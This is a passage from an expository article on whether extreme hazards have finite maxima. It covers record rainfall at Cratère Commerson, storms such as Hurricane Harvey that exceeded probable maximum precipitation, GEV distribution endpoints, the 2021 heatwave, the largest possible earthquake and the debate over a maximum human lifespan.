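In February 2007 Cyclone Gamede looped past the same island, stalling for a while about 400 km away and never coming much closer than 200 km. *World record rainfalls (72-hour and four-day accumulations) at Cratère Commerson, Réunion Island* (Quetelard, Bessemoulin and colleagues, 2024) reports the rainfall collected by a gauge 2,310 meters up in the island's highlands. The table compares the paper's figures with the curve, except that the four-day value is the 96-hour total from WMO's *Records of Weather and Climate Extremes* (2025). That total is slightly higher than the 4,869 mm the paper gives for four fixed observation days.

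| Duration | Curve | Cratère Commerson, 2007 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,915 mm | 1,625 mm | −290 mm |
| 2 days | 2,671 mm | 2,463 mm | −208 mm |
| 3 days | 3,245 mm | 3,929 mm | +684 mm |
| 4 days | 3,725 mm | 4,936 mm | +1,211 mm |
| 5 days | 4,147 mm | 4,979 mm | +832 mm |
| 6 days | 4,526 mm | 5,075 mm | +549 mm |

The storm broke the records because heavy rain kept falling on the same slopes, although its rainfall over an hour or a day was never a record. A cyclone's winds push moist air up the island's mountains, and at Commerson this lifting is strong whatever the wind direction.

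The new three-day total exceeded the old record by more than a fifth, so the gauge might be suspected of error. Technicians had calibrated it in December 2006, and they found no fault in January or April 2007. Strong wind tends to blow rain past a gauge, so the true depth was probably greater. A second gauge, at Hell-Bourg, recorded 3,264 mm in 72 hours, which on its own would have broken the old record and slightly exceeded the curve.

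Raising the curve to cover the new four-day total without changing its slope would increase its coefficient from 16.4 to about 21.7, and its values at every duration by about a third. The one-hour value would rise from 417 to about 550 mm, even though the slow cyclone that produced the four-day total had unremarkable hourly rain. Steepening the curve instead would avoid this but raise the values for months and years.

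### Why the curve has to rise

The largest value in a set of rainfall measurements can only stay the same or increase as the set grows. If a gauge's yearly maxima are independent and the climate is steady, the newest of n years has the largest maximum so far with probability 1/n, since each year is equally likely to hold the record. The expected number of record years in a century is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. In a thousand years it is about 7.5, and it keeps growing without limit as new records become rarer.

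This holds even if rainfall has a physical upper bound, though new records would then eventually approach the bound in smaller and smaller steps. A broken record is therefore no evidence against a bound, and a long period without a new record is weak evidence that one exists. New gauges also raise the curve. The gauge at Cratère Commerson, which opened in 1968, recorded a world-record four-day rainfall in 1980 and a higher one in 2007.

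The curve falls only when somebody withdraws a record. A published report gave Cherrapunji's rainfall for one day in June 2003 as 1,840 mm, which would have been a new 24-hour record, but an investigation found that the figure was a misprint. The National Weather Service still lists 1,400 mm in ten hours at Muduchaideng in Inner Mongolia in 1977, marked as questionable, which would be about 140 mm above the curve.

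### Giving the envelope a probability

An envelope is more useful if an analyst can say how often events will exceed it. Castellarin, Vogel and Matalas (2005), in *Probabilistic behavior of a regional envelope curve*, worked out how to do this for the largest floods in a region.

Suppose a region has 200 rain gauges with 50 years of readings each, and that their yearly maxima follow one distribution after adjusting for local differences in scale. Together they hold 10,000 station-years. If all of these were independent, the largest rescaled value would be roughly the 10,000-year rainfall, and a curve through it would have an annual exceedance probability of about 1 in 10,000 at a typical gauge. But one storm wets many gauges, so their readings are not independent. If the 200 gauges provide only as much information as 40 independent ones, the effective sample is 2,000 station-years and the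 probability is nearer 1 in 2,000. As the records lengthen, the curve tends to rise and its exceedance probability falls.

Castellarin (2007), in *Probabilistic envelope curves for design flood estimation at ungauged sites*, gives a procedure for real flood records that aims to estimate a rare flood on an unmeasured river from its drainage area alone. Castellarin, Merz and Blöschl (2009), in *Probabilistic envelope curves for extreme rainfall events*, extended the idea to rainfall at 208 gauges in northern and central Italy, for durations from 15 minutes to 24 hours. The approach can also be applied to published maxima. Vogel, Matalas and colleagues (2007), in *An assessment of exceedance probabilities of envelope curves*, studied 226 American rivers and obtained fairly consistent average exceedance probabilities both for an envelope over the record floods and for one over the PMF estimates.

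The world-record curve is poorly suited to this calculation, which requires a known number of sites, known record lengths and reasonably similar conditions. The world list mixes records from every climate. Some of its entries also come from bucket surveys, so the number of sites is unknown, because any trough or jar could have yielded a record if a great storm had passed over it.

### Where engineers still use these methods

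Hershfield's formula is still used mainly because it is quick. The 1973 manual recommends it where dew point and wind records are lacking, mostly for basins up to about 1,000 square kilometers, and notes that the user need not be a meteorologist. Salas and colleagues list applications in India, Malaysia, Colombia, Austria, the Czech Republic and Spain, several of them with K values fitted to local records. The formula's accuracy is hard to judge because Hershfield's original results differed from storm-based estimates in both directions, occasionally by more than a factor of two, and the true maximums were unknown.

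Some agencies check the storm-based method against statistical estimates. After a catastrophic storm in Henan in August 1975, Chinese agencies compiled a national map of 24-hour PMP from statistical estimates, maximized storms and frequency analysis. Hong Kong's Civil Engineering and Development Department used a statistical estimate as a benchmark when it updated its four-hour PMP by storm transposition.

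Designers still use regional envelopes for floods, since they may have nothing else for an unmeasured river. Bertola, Castellarin and colleagues (2022) calculated envelopes and their return periods from more than 7,000 European gauges, and found that the slope of the envelopes varied substantially between regions.

CEDD also compared its new PMP with world rainfall records. This comparison can reveal an absurdly high estimate, but it is a weak test of an estimate for a particular place, because rainfall can vary greatly over short distances. During the four days in which Cratère Commerson received 4,869 mm, the gauge at Les Avirons, on the same island, received 130 mm.

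## Have real storms exceeded the published maxima?

A fair test compares a storm with the PMP already published for the same place, duration and area. Several storms have exceeded that value, most by less than 20 percent and some by only 1 to 3 percent. When the margin is that small, whether a storm exceeded the PMP can depend on who analyzed the rainfall.

### Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey stalled near the Texas coast in late August 2017 and rained on the same region for days. *Hurricane Harvey highlights* (2019), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compares the rain near Houston with Hydrometeorological Report No. 51, the 1978 federal PMP report for the eastern United States. The study takes its rainfall depths from Stage IV, a national analysis that combines radar and rain gauge readings.

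| Area, over 72 hours | Harvey | 1978 PMP | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 square miles | 805 mm | 780 mm | 3.2% |
| 10,000 square miles | 686 mm | 673 mm | 1.9% |

The study concludes that engineers should not regard PMP estimates as overly conservative.

Kappel and Hultstrand (2018), in *Hurricane Harvey*, used a different rainfall analysis and a different PMP. Their firm, Applied Weather Associates, completed a new PMP study for Texas in 2016. They first maximized Harvey's rainfall for moisture, which raised it very little because the sea that supplied the storm was at 86°F and the maximum for that place and season was 87°F. The resulting factor is 1.02 in their text and 1.04 in their table.

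Harvey's rainfall, maximized for moisture, exceeded the Texas PMP only over 20,000 square miles, by 0.6 percent in 96 hours and 4.4 percent in 120 hours. Dividing out the moisture factor gives the rain that actually fell, which was about 0.4 to 2.4 percent above the PMP in 120 hours and slightly below it in 96 hours. The federal report stops at 72 hours, so it has no values for the durations at which Harvey exceeded the Texas estimates. Harvey also far exceeded the Texas estimates for tropical storms alone, but it stayed mostly within the overall PMP because other types of storm had set higher values.

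Harvey was extreme because heavy rain covered a huge area for several days, but its totals at single gauges were less exceptional. The Harris County Flood Control District puts the storm's largest four-day total, 1,204 mm at Clear Creek, at 95 percent of PMP, but does not say which PMP estimate it used. Over 12 hours, the county's wettest gauge recorded 531 mm in Harvey, compared with 719 mm in Tropical Storm Allison in 2001.

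The 13 mm excess over 10,000 square miles would disappear if Stage IV overstated the average depth by 2 percent. *How Much Did It Really Rain During Harvey?* (Nielsen-Gammon, Bokn and colleagues, 2019) compares two analysis programs and varies the gauge networks to test how much such choices change the storm's totals. The safest conclusion is that Harvey roughly reached the published maximum over thousands of square miles and probably exceeded some versions of it.

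This had little effect on most dams. Texas regulators contacted the owners of 340 dams in the storm area, and only one owner of a high-hazard dam reported damage. Four dams failed, all exempt from state rules. Many owners of small dams said a storm in April 2016, which dropped more than 430 mm in a few hours, had been more serious. Small basins flood within hours, so a five-day total over 20,000 square miles is a poor guide to whether small dams have big enough spillways.

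### How close earlier storms came

John Riedel and Louis Schreiner of the National Weather Service made a much broader comparison in NOAA's *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (1980). They searched about 675 storms east of the 105th meridian and 139 west of the Continental Divide for any that had reached half of PMP. They found 177 in the east, where they checked 30 combinations of area and duration, and 66 in the west, where they checked six. The table counts only rainfall over 10 square miles in 6 or 24 hours, so one storm can appear twice.

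| Share of PMP reached | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 59 | 77 |
| At least 60% | 32 | 39 |
| At least 70% | 19 | 13 |
| At least 80% | 7 | 4 |
| At least 90% | 3 | 0 |

Averaged over 10 square miles, the area used for the PMP, rainfall reached 97 percent of the six-hour PMP at Smethport in 1942 and 89 percent at Cherry Creek, Colorado, in 1935. Both storms seemed to exceed the PMP because their reported depths fell at single points. At Cherry Creek, that depth was 610 mm in under six hours.

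The eastern storms were almost certain to stay below 100 percent of PMP, because the envelope in the 1978 report, which Schreiner and Riedel also wrote, covered the same storm catalog. The counts are more useful for showing how few storms control the estimates. A handful of very extreme eastern storms, moved across wide regions, had raised PMP far above nearly everything else on record.

The counts also omit some high percentages, because Riedel and Schreiner used only the deepest rainfall in each storm. In January 1943, Hoegees Camp in southern California received 655 mm in 24 hours, or 76 percent of its PMP. Mount Wilson, a few miles away, received 516 mm, which was 82 percent of its lower PMP.

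### Exceedances outside the United States

Britain has several well-documented cases. Its engineers still use maxima published in the *Flood Studies Report* of 1975. Faulkner, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Improving PMP and PMF estimation for UK reservoir safety*, list nine rainfall totals above those values, from eight storms. All nine are depths at a point. These five came after 1975:

| Place and date | Duration | Rain | PMP | Excess |
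|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax, May 1989 | 2 hours | 193 mm | 162 mm | 19% |
| Seathwaite Fell, November 2009 | 72 hours | about 565 mm | 457 mm | 24% |
| Sgurr an Fhuarain, October 2014 | 96 hours | about 565 mm | 497 mm | 14% |
| Honister Pass, December 2015 | 24 hours | 341 mm | 316 mm | 8% |
| Thirlmere, December 2015 | 48 hours | 405 mm | 366 mm | 11% |

The totals for Seathwaite Fell and Sgurr an Fhuarain are interpolations between gauges. The gauge in the valley below Seathwaite Fell recorded 456 mm in three days, very close to the PMP. Honister Pass is a stronger case, because several investigations found no reason to doubt its gauge.

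The other four storms hit southern and eastern England between 1917 and 1960, lasted 3 to 15 hours and exceeded PMP by 1 to 3 percent. The 1975 maxima were therefore slightly below rainfall already measured. Colin Clark, a hydrologist writing in Water Power Magazine, disputes two of these cases. Newspapers reported that the 1917 rain at Bruton lasted about 12 hours, not 8, and the figure for Horncastle in 1960 pairs one gauge's depth with another's duration. PMP is higher for longer durations, so neither storm may have exceeded it. However, Clark estimates that Martinstown received 350 mm in 1955, not 280, which would raise that excess from 1 percent to 26 percent.

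Faulkner and colleagues also rejected five apparent exceedances. A search for the highest readings in a large database will pick up its worst errors too. A gauge at Portmoak in Scotland, for example, had supposedly recorded 711 mm in 96 hours, more than twice the PMP, but weather summaries for that period described dry interludes.

The evidence for floods is weaker. Of 15 British floods that the team compared with the PMF, five appeared to exceed it by 25 to 199 percent, but nobody had measured those five at a gauging station. The ten measured floods reached at most 78 percent of the PMF. That is only partly reassuring, since a flood that exceeded the PMF would probably wreck the gauge. The most credible case is Stobshiel Reservoir in Scotland, where the flow in August 1948 was about 40 cubic meters per second, compared with a PMF of 32.

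South Africa's estimates date from 1972 and rest on about 30 years of rainfall. Johnson and Smithers (2019), in *Methods for the estimation of extreme rainfall events*, describe a 2007 reassessment in which six severe storms exceeded the curves for large areas "on numerous occasions". The curves came from maximized storms, but the analysts had not maximized these six for moisture. Johnson has since produced generally higher one-day values in *Updating The Estimation Of 1 Day Probable Maximum Precipitation In South Africa*.

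A 2005 storm in western India exceeded the country's 1989 estimates by 240 mm, according to Clark, who gives neither the duration nor the area. Clark had helped produce a higher set of Indian estimates, which critics had earlier dismissed as excessive. Dam engineers in Gujarat now use those higher estimates.

### Near misses and smaller design floods

Some famous storms did not exceed a PMP, including Hurricane Helene, which caused catastrophic floods in western North Carolina in September 2024. Kappel and Venticinque (2025), in *Analysis of Historic Rainfall from Hurricane Helene*, calculate average rainfall depths above 760 mm over 10 square miles and above 635 mm over 100 square miles, for both 48 and 72 hours. In places, the rainfall exceeded that of the region's largest recorded storms, including the July 1916 storm that Arthur Morgan's engineers had ruled out for Ohio. It stayed below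 the PMP at the location analyzed in the paper because other types of storm had set higher values. Kappel and Venticinque's firm had produced the PMP studies it was checking.

Typhoon Rusa dropped 880 mm of rain in 24 hours at Gangneung, South Korea, in 2002. Kim, Won and Chung (2006), in *The scale of typhoon RUSA*, found that the observed rain reached 96 percent of the existing PMP. It exceeded the 24-hour values, over areas up to 2,000 square kilometers, only after they multiplied it by a moisture factor of 1.29. The adjusted total is a reason to raise the PMP, but the measured rain did not exceed it. The measurements were incomplete, though, because many gauges near the storm's center stopped reporting. Chikamori estimated from the river's flow that rain over the basin may have exceeded 1,000 mm, compared with 898 mm at the gauge.

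The August 1975 storm in Henan, China, destroyed the Banqiao dam and showed that its design flood was too small, but it is not a clear case of rain exceeding a PMP. Engineers had sized the dam for a flood of stated probability, usually given as the 1,000-year flood, and Chinese agencies compiled their national PMP map only after the disaster.

A published maximum can also conflict with another estimate, even if no storm has exceeded it. *Reservoir safety a new model to estimate long term period rainfall* reports that a statistical model gave 10,000-year rainfalls considerably higher than PMP in many parts of Britain. Either estimate could have been wrong. Clark reports that the replacement model cut the 10,000-year values by up to nearly 200 mm at some sites, and thinks the new values are too low.

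### Revisions are larger than most exceedances

Harvey's rainfall exceeded the federal PMP by 2 to 3 percent, far less than the 10 to 60 percent by which meteorologists have raised or cut regional estimates.

Changes for individual basins have been larger still. The National Academies give a range of −63 to +63 percent for the federal revisions of the 1990s in the Pacific Northwest and California, although their table for the Northwest reaches +98 percent for one-hour rain in December. Across 38 Californian basins, the 24-hour PMP changed by between −32 and +41 percent, with an average of zero. Even within one region, the direction of change can depend on the duration. A later study of the northern Colorado Rockies raised one-hour PMP by an average of 21.6 percent and cut 24-hour PMP by 52 percent.

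A storm can force meteorologists to raise a PMP estimate, but lowering one depends on their judgment, and local rainfall records may never show whether they were right. Suppose a basin's PMP is based on a storm that hit 200 miles away, and meteorologists later conclude that the storm could not have reached the basin. The new PMP might be 40 percent lower and still exceed any rainfall measured there, so only a future storm could show that it was too low.

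### What an exceedance proves

If an accurately measured storm exceeds an estimate, any physical upper bound must be at least as high as the rain that fell. The storm doesn't show how much higher the bound is, or whether there is one. Harvey's 805 mm over 5,000 square miles is consistent with a bound of 810 mm, a bound of 2,000 mm or no bound.

Critics could call PMP irrefutable, because meteorologists can add each record storm to the catalog and publish a higher maximum. Kappel and Hultstrand are open to this criticism. They describe PMP as a theoretical upper limit, but also write that PMP events "can and do occur". They treat the two places where Harvey exceeded their values as minor exceptions and conclude that the storm confirmed their study, so it is hard to tell how much rain they would have counted as evidence against it.

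The charge of unfalsifiability holds for the claim that some bound exists, which no amount of rain could disprove, but not for any particular estimate, since a single storm can show that it is too low. The more useful claim to test is that the method usually finds the bound or comes close. We can test this by checking how often later storms exceed the method's estimates, and by how much.

The Texas study's estimates held up fairly well against Harvey. For large areas and durations over a day, Harvey's rainfall far exceeded that of any storm previously observed in the United States, but it exceeded the study's estimates, published a year earlier, by less than 5 percent. Harvey is only one storm, however, and it could have been wetter if it had moved more slowly. The British estimates did worse. Faulkner and colleagues thought the evidence was already so clear that finding more exceedances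 would hardly strengthen the case for replacing the method.

Defenders can reply that PMP is only a design convention, which a storm cannot refute. The World Meteorological Organization's 1973 manual gave an "operational definition" along these lines, which the National Academies reprint. It defines PMP as the steps hydrometeorologists follow to reach the answers they give engineers. But the 1986 edition's assurance of virtually no risk is a claim about the weather and can be false. The 2009 edition dropped the operational definition.

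Defending PMP as a convention works as a reply, but an engineer who does so can no longer tell people below a dam that a larger flood is impossible, and that assurance made a maximum attractive. Australian researchers whom Faulkner and colleagues cite are more careful. They allow a small chance that a storm will exceed the "operational estimate", but no chance that it will exceed the theoretical PMP.

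### How many exceedances to expect

Even a very good estimate will occasionally be exceeded somewhere, because small chances add up. The expected number of exceedances is roughly the annual chance at one place multiplied by the number of independent places and the number of years.

The region covered by the 1978 federal report is almost 2 million square miles, enough for 400 separate areas of 5,000 square miles. From 1978 to Harvey in 2017, that gives 400 × 39 = 15,600 chances for a storm to exceed the 72-hour PMP. Kappel and Hultstrand put the annual probability of PMP at one in a million or less. At one in a million, the expected number of exceedances is about 0.016, and at one in 10,000 it is about 1.6. Storms can also straddle the areas or exceed the PMP for other durations. Even if this multiplied the chances by ten, the expected number at one in a million would be only 0.16.

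If Harvey did exceed the federal estimate, a one-in-a-million probability of exceedance therefore looks too low for that estimate and that size of area. The calculation is crude because it treats Minnesota like the Gulf Coast, and testing the estimate because of Harvey biases the result. A single storm is also not enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten.

In Britain, the chance of rainfall exceeding PMP varies from place to place. The December 2015 storm exceeded PMP at both Honister Pass and Thirlmere, which are 11 km apart. Faulkner and colleagues report that a recalibrated statistical model gives Thirlmere's 48-hour rainfall a return period of 7,000 years, but Honister's 24-hour rainfall only 131 years. If the Honister estimate is right and the climate stays steady, Honister has about a 53 percent chance in a century of at least matching its 2015 rainfall, which was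 25 mm above its published PMP.

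## Can data show that a hazard has a finite maximum?

Evidence that rainfall has a maximum has to come from the pattern of values below it, because no single storm can prove that a maximum exists. Koutsoyiannis, for example, checked whether the values in Hershfield's data bunched near a ceiling and found that they did not. Statisticians look for this kind of pattern by fitting a probability distribution to the highest values in a record and checking whether the distribution has a finite upper limit.

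### The curve and its endpoint

The usual curve is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. It plays the same role for maxima as the bell curve does for averages. Suppose someone takes the largest of many independent measurements, such as the wettest day of a year. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed form as the number of measurements grows, the form must be a GEV distribution, whatever process produced the measurements. The chance that a year's maximum stays at or below a depth z is

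$$F(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location parameter μ shifts the curve along the scale of depths, and the scale parameter σ stretches it. The shape parameter ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is negative, the square bracket shrinks to zero at a depth of μ − σ/ξ, called the endpoint. F reaches 1 there, so greater depths have zero probability. If ξ is zero or positive, there is no endpoint, and a positive ξ gives a heavy tail, in which very large values stay fairly likely.

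The depth with an annual exceedance probability of p is

$$z_p = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{[-\ln(1-p)]^{-\xi} - 1\right\}$$

Consider a hypothetical gauge with μ = 50 mm and σ = 15 mm.

| Shape ξ | 100-year depth | Million-year depth | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 87 mm | 99 mm | 100 mm |
| −0.1 | 105 mm | 162 mm | 200 mm |
| −0.05 | 112 mm | 200 mm | 350 mm |
| −0.01 | 117 mm | 244 mm | 1,550 mm |
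| 0 | 119 mm | 257 mm | none |
| +0.1 | 138 mm | 497 mm | none |

Changing ξ from −0.1 to −0.01 raises the million-year depth by half but makes the endpoint nearly eight times larger, because the endpoint formula divides by ξ.

### Why a short record cannot settle the matter

The 100-year depths for ξ = −0.05 and ξ = −0.01 differ by only 5 mm. A gauge with 50 or 100 years of readings covers only the range where the two curves nearly coincide, and chance variation in which storms hit the gauge easily hides the difference.

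For ξ near zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 0.7 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.1 for fifty years. If the estimate is −0.05, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to +0.15. With μ and σ held fixed, the endpoint could be 110 mm or higher, or there might be no endpoint. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take nearly 5,000 years of readings in an unchanging climate.

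Analysts can get more data by pooling nearby gauges, or by using every value above a high threshold instead of one value a year. Above a threshold u, the matching curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has the same ξ and its own scale σ, and ends at u − σ/ξ if ξ is negative. The theory is exact only in the limit as u approaches the top of the distribution. Lowering the threshold adds data but includes ordinary events, whose pattern may differ from that of the rarest ones, while raising it may leave too few values to fit. Much of the disagreement over rain, and nearly all of the disagreement over human lifespan, is about where to set the threshold.

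### What the rainfall records show

Most analyses of rain-gauge records find no finite maximum. In a 2013 global survey cited by the National Academies, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis fitted the GEV distribution to yearly maximum daily rainfall in 15,137 records, each 40 to 163 years long. Their estimates of the shape parameter ξ depended strongly on record length. After correcting for this, they concluded that the unbounded, heavy-tailed form of the distribution fitted best.

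The National Academies also plotted estimates of ξ for individual stations and seasons across the contiguous United States. Many are zero or higher, though some of the spread among the estimates is sampling error. Analyses of more than 5,000 American flood records give similar results. The committee concluded that statistical evidence points to unbounded, heavy-tailed distributions for precipitation and does not support a bound.

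A newer study weakens the second half of that conclusion. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) simulated 10,560 years of American weather with a machine-learning program trained on a reconstruction of past weather. They fitted the tail at each grid cell to the 499 highest daily rainfalls. The estimated ξ was negative in 56 percent of cells, which implies a finite maximum there.

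The estimates fell as they raised the threshold. With so many simulated years, they could also count how often a given depth occurred and compare the count with the fitted curve. Curves fitted to annual maxima, the usual method, gave 1,000-year and 10,000-year depths that were much too high, especially in the wettest cells. Ben Alaya and colleagues had found a similar bias in 2020 in 1,750 years of output from a regional climate model. The wettest day of a typical year may not be extreme enough to show how the rarest storms behave. If so, some of the positive values from real gauges result from the low thresholds that analysts have to use when records are short.

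Paciorek and Cooley caution that the program may produce a lighter tail than real weather has. Its grid cells are one degree across, so each value is an average over roughly 10,000 square kilometers, whereas a gauge measures rain at a point. Even with their very large sample, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 in ξ at each cell, which is too large to distinguish −0.05 from zero. The sample was large enough to estimate most 100,000-year depths with a standard error below 15 percent. The evidence is still weak both for a bound on rainfall and for a heavy tail.

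### The finite atmosphere

Rainfall must have an upper limit because the atmosphere holds a finite amount of water. Statisticians can accept this and still fit unbounded curves, because a fitted tail is an extrapolation. The true distribution could follow a heavy-tailed curve through every depth that anyone will ever measure and bend towards a limit only at much greater depths.

Fitting an unbounded curve also does less harm than "unbounded" suggests. With ξ = +0.1, the hypothetical gauge has about a 1 in 2 billion billion chance of receiving 10 meters of rain in one day in any given year. No spillway design depends on whether that chance should be zero, although the far tail can greatly affect a calculation of average loss.

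The objection, like Horton's remark about the barnyard fowl, shows that a limit exists but does not help find it. Horton worked on the physics of maximum rainfall until his death in 1945 and never completed a theory. The National Academies found that no theory derived from basic physics has since established that an upper bound exists or how large it would be.

Even an engineer who is certain that a bound exists gains little by estimating it from gauge data. At ξ = −0.3, the endpoint is 100 mm and the million-year depth is 99 mm, so the million-year depth would do just as well. When ξ is negative but near zero, the endpoint is far above any depth of practical interest and changes sharply whenever the data change. If the estimate of ξ is positive, there is no endpoint. The million-year depth is also uncertain, tripling between ξ = −0.1 and ξ = +0.1, but it is always finite.

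### The heat of June 2021

If data can locate a maximum for any weather hazard, they should be able to for heat, because records of extreme temperature usually give a negative ξ. Nearly all of Paciorek and Cooley's estimates of ξ for temperature were negative, and they barely changed with the threshold.

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada killed hundreds of people and broke many records by wide margins. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted GEV distributions to summer maximums from 438 stations in the American part of the region, using only data from 1950 to 2020. When they treated each station separately and allowed for the warming trend from greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature exceeded the fitted endpoint at more than 38 percent of stations, which means it had zero probability under the fitted distributions.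 Two earlier studies had run into the same problem.

In one of these studies, Philip and colleagues then included the 2021 temperatures in the fit, which guarantees that the fitted curve treats the event as possible. In the other, Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that including them made the curves fit poorly at many stations, as if the 2021 values came from a different distribution.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on this without using the 2021 data. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth to the model cut the share of "impossible" stations to 28 percent. Assuming that the climate of extremes varies smoothly from place to place reduced it to 10.3 percent, and accounting for how one heatwave affects many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 percent. At the remaining stations, the observed temperature still fell within the 95 percent uncertainty range for the endpoint.

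This is a real improvement, since much of the failure came from analyzing each station without using data from its neighbors. But the researchers built the model after the heatwave, knowing what it had to explain. At many coastal stations, the model also worked by giving ξ a value just below zero, which made the endpoint finite but so high that it rules out very little.

Weather forecasters had predicted the extreme temperatures several days in advance. Their models calculate the motion and heating of the air, and could produce temperatures that had zero probability under the fitted curves.

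Analysts still use fitted endpoints in planning. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026) treats the GEV endpoint as the highest possible temperature when assessing worst cases for the French power system. It also calculates an uncertainty range for the endpoint, and after 2021 a planner would be wise to look at the top of that range. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, avoids the problem by modifying the curve so that it has no hard upper limit. The modified version forecast new extremes of heat and sea level better than the ordinary GEV distribution, so a curve without a limit can be more useful even for a quantity that probably has one.

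### The largest possible earthquake

Seismologists often assume that earthquakes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, becoming about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, up to some maximum magnitude M. A region's M matters for nuclear plants and other critical sites, and the catalog of recorded earthquakes is the natural place to look for it.

Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, asked whether an earthquake catalog can be used to distinguish a lower value of the maximum magnitude M from a higher one. Earthquakes below the lower maximum follow the same pattern under either value, so the only useful evidence is whether any earthquake has exceeded the lower maximum and, if none has, how many earthquakes the catalog contains.

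Suppose a region has recorded ten earthquakes above magnitude 7 and none above 8. If magnitudes had no limit, each of the ten would have had a 90 percent chance of staying below 8, so the chance that all ten did is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. Such a record could easily occur without any limit. A test with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly accepting a maximum of 8, and no more than a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true one, would need a catalog of about 90 such earthquakes.

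Japan has one of the best earthquake records in the world, with 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between 684 and 2012. Even so, a test of a maximum magnitude of 9 against no maximum would wrongly keep the maximum about 7 percent of the time. Holschneider and colleagues call an infinite magnitude "physically absurd", but they could not reject it using the catalogs they examined.

For northwestern Switzerland, they took the lowest and highest credible maximums for each of eight zones from an earlier study of nuclear sites. Telling the two maximums apart, with a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, would take about 500 to 3,700 years of earthquake data, depending on the zone.

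The same difficulty prevents a useful upper confidence limit on M. The Japanese data are most probable if M is exactly 9.0, the size of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. They become less probable as the assumed M rises, but only by a factor of about 14 even if M is infinite. All very high values of M therefore fit the record about equally well. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, proved more generally that at any level of confidence, the interval for M has some chance of extending to infinity. A Bayesian analyst can make the interval finite by assuming a largest allowable M in advance, but the result then depends heavily on that assumption.

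Some researchers still try to calculate a maximum from data. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) applies newer methods for truncated tails to earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands, and gives upper confidence bounds for the maximum magnitude. Such bounds are informative only if the data include values close enough to the cutoff to reveal it, or if other knowledge narrows the possibilities.

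Holschneider and colleagues recommend replacing M with the largest earthquake expected in a stated period, such as 50 years, for which exact confidence intervals are easy to calculate. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009), a study of Japan's catalog from 1923 to 2007, had proposed much the same replacement because estimates of M were unstable. Holschneider and colleagues suggest estimating M itself from long geological records and physical models of faults. They think satellite measurements of ground movement would add little because those measurements cover the same years as the catalog.

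### The longest possible life

The method is most likely to work on human lifespan, although that is not an engineering hazard. Whole countries register births and deaths, so the samples are huge and researchers can check an unusually long life against documents. Statisticians still disagree about whether lifespan has a limit.

In *Human life is unlimited* (2017), Rootzén and Zholud argued that the data on people who live past 110 show no sign of a finite maximum lifespan. They later joined Belzile, Davison and colleagues in a broader review, *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), which fitted generalized Pareto distributions to several national datasets combined, starting from three different ages.

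| Data used | Estimated maximum lifespan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from age 105 | about 135 years | 131 to 143 |
| Deaths from age 108 | about 147 years | 133 to more than 180 |
| Deaths from age 110 | above 180 years, if finite | 131 to apparently no limit |

The estimated limit recedes as the analysis concentrates on the oldest people. Belzile and colleagues explain this by how the risk of death changes with age. It rises until at least 105, and a curve fitted mainly to people of about 100 extends the rise until survival becomes impossible. From around 109, however, the risk appears to level off at about 50 percent a year, and a constant risk implies no endpoint. (It does not imply immortality. A person of 110 would have to win 20 coin tosses in a row to reach 130, a chance of about one in a million.)

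Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, reached the opposite conclusion from registers covering everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022. They fitted the tail to about 49,000 people who passed 100. The estimates of ξ were −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with confidence intervals well below zero. They corrected for people who were already very old when the records began and for those still alive when the records ended. Belzile and colleagues had criticized earlier studies for neglecting these corrections.

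For the most common Belgian group, widowed women of Belgian origin living in an institution at 100, the fitted scale is 2.117 years, so the endpoint is

$$100 + \frac{2.117}{0.1354} \approx 115.6 \text{ years}$$

Similar women living alone have an endpoint of 120.7 years. Robben and Kleinow point out that living arrangements partly reflect health, so the gap need not be an effect of the arrangement. But the gap also makes it hard to read the endpoint as a biological limit, because moving into a nursing home does not take five years off the longest life that human biology allows. Across all groups, the median endpoint is 117.6 years in Belgium and 117.7 in the Netherlands. The Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment lived to 122. She was not in either register, so her life does not contradict the fit, but a limit on human life should also apply in France.

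The confidence intervals for ξ are narrow, but they depend on the curve being right from age 100 upwards. Robben and Kleinow found that the curve closely matches the observed ages and that other thresholds still give a finite endpoint. However, only about 3 percent of the Belgians in the fit were last observed above age 106, so the ages at which mortality may level off have little influence on the result.

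Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, offer a reason why careful studies keep disagreeing. They analyzed mortality in twelve countries for people born between the mid-19th century and 1910. In every country, the data supported a leveling off of mortality, but it began about a quarter of a year later for each successive birth year. For the most recent generations, it began after age 108, where the counts are very small. A study that starts at a fixed age can therefore observe one generation while its risk of death is still rising and another after that risk has leveled off.

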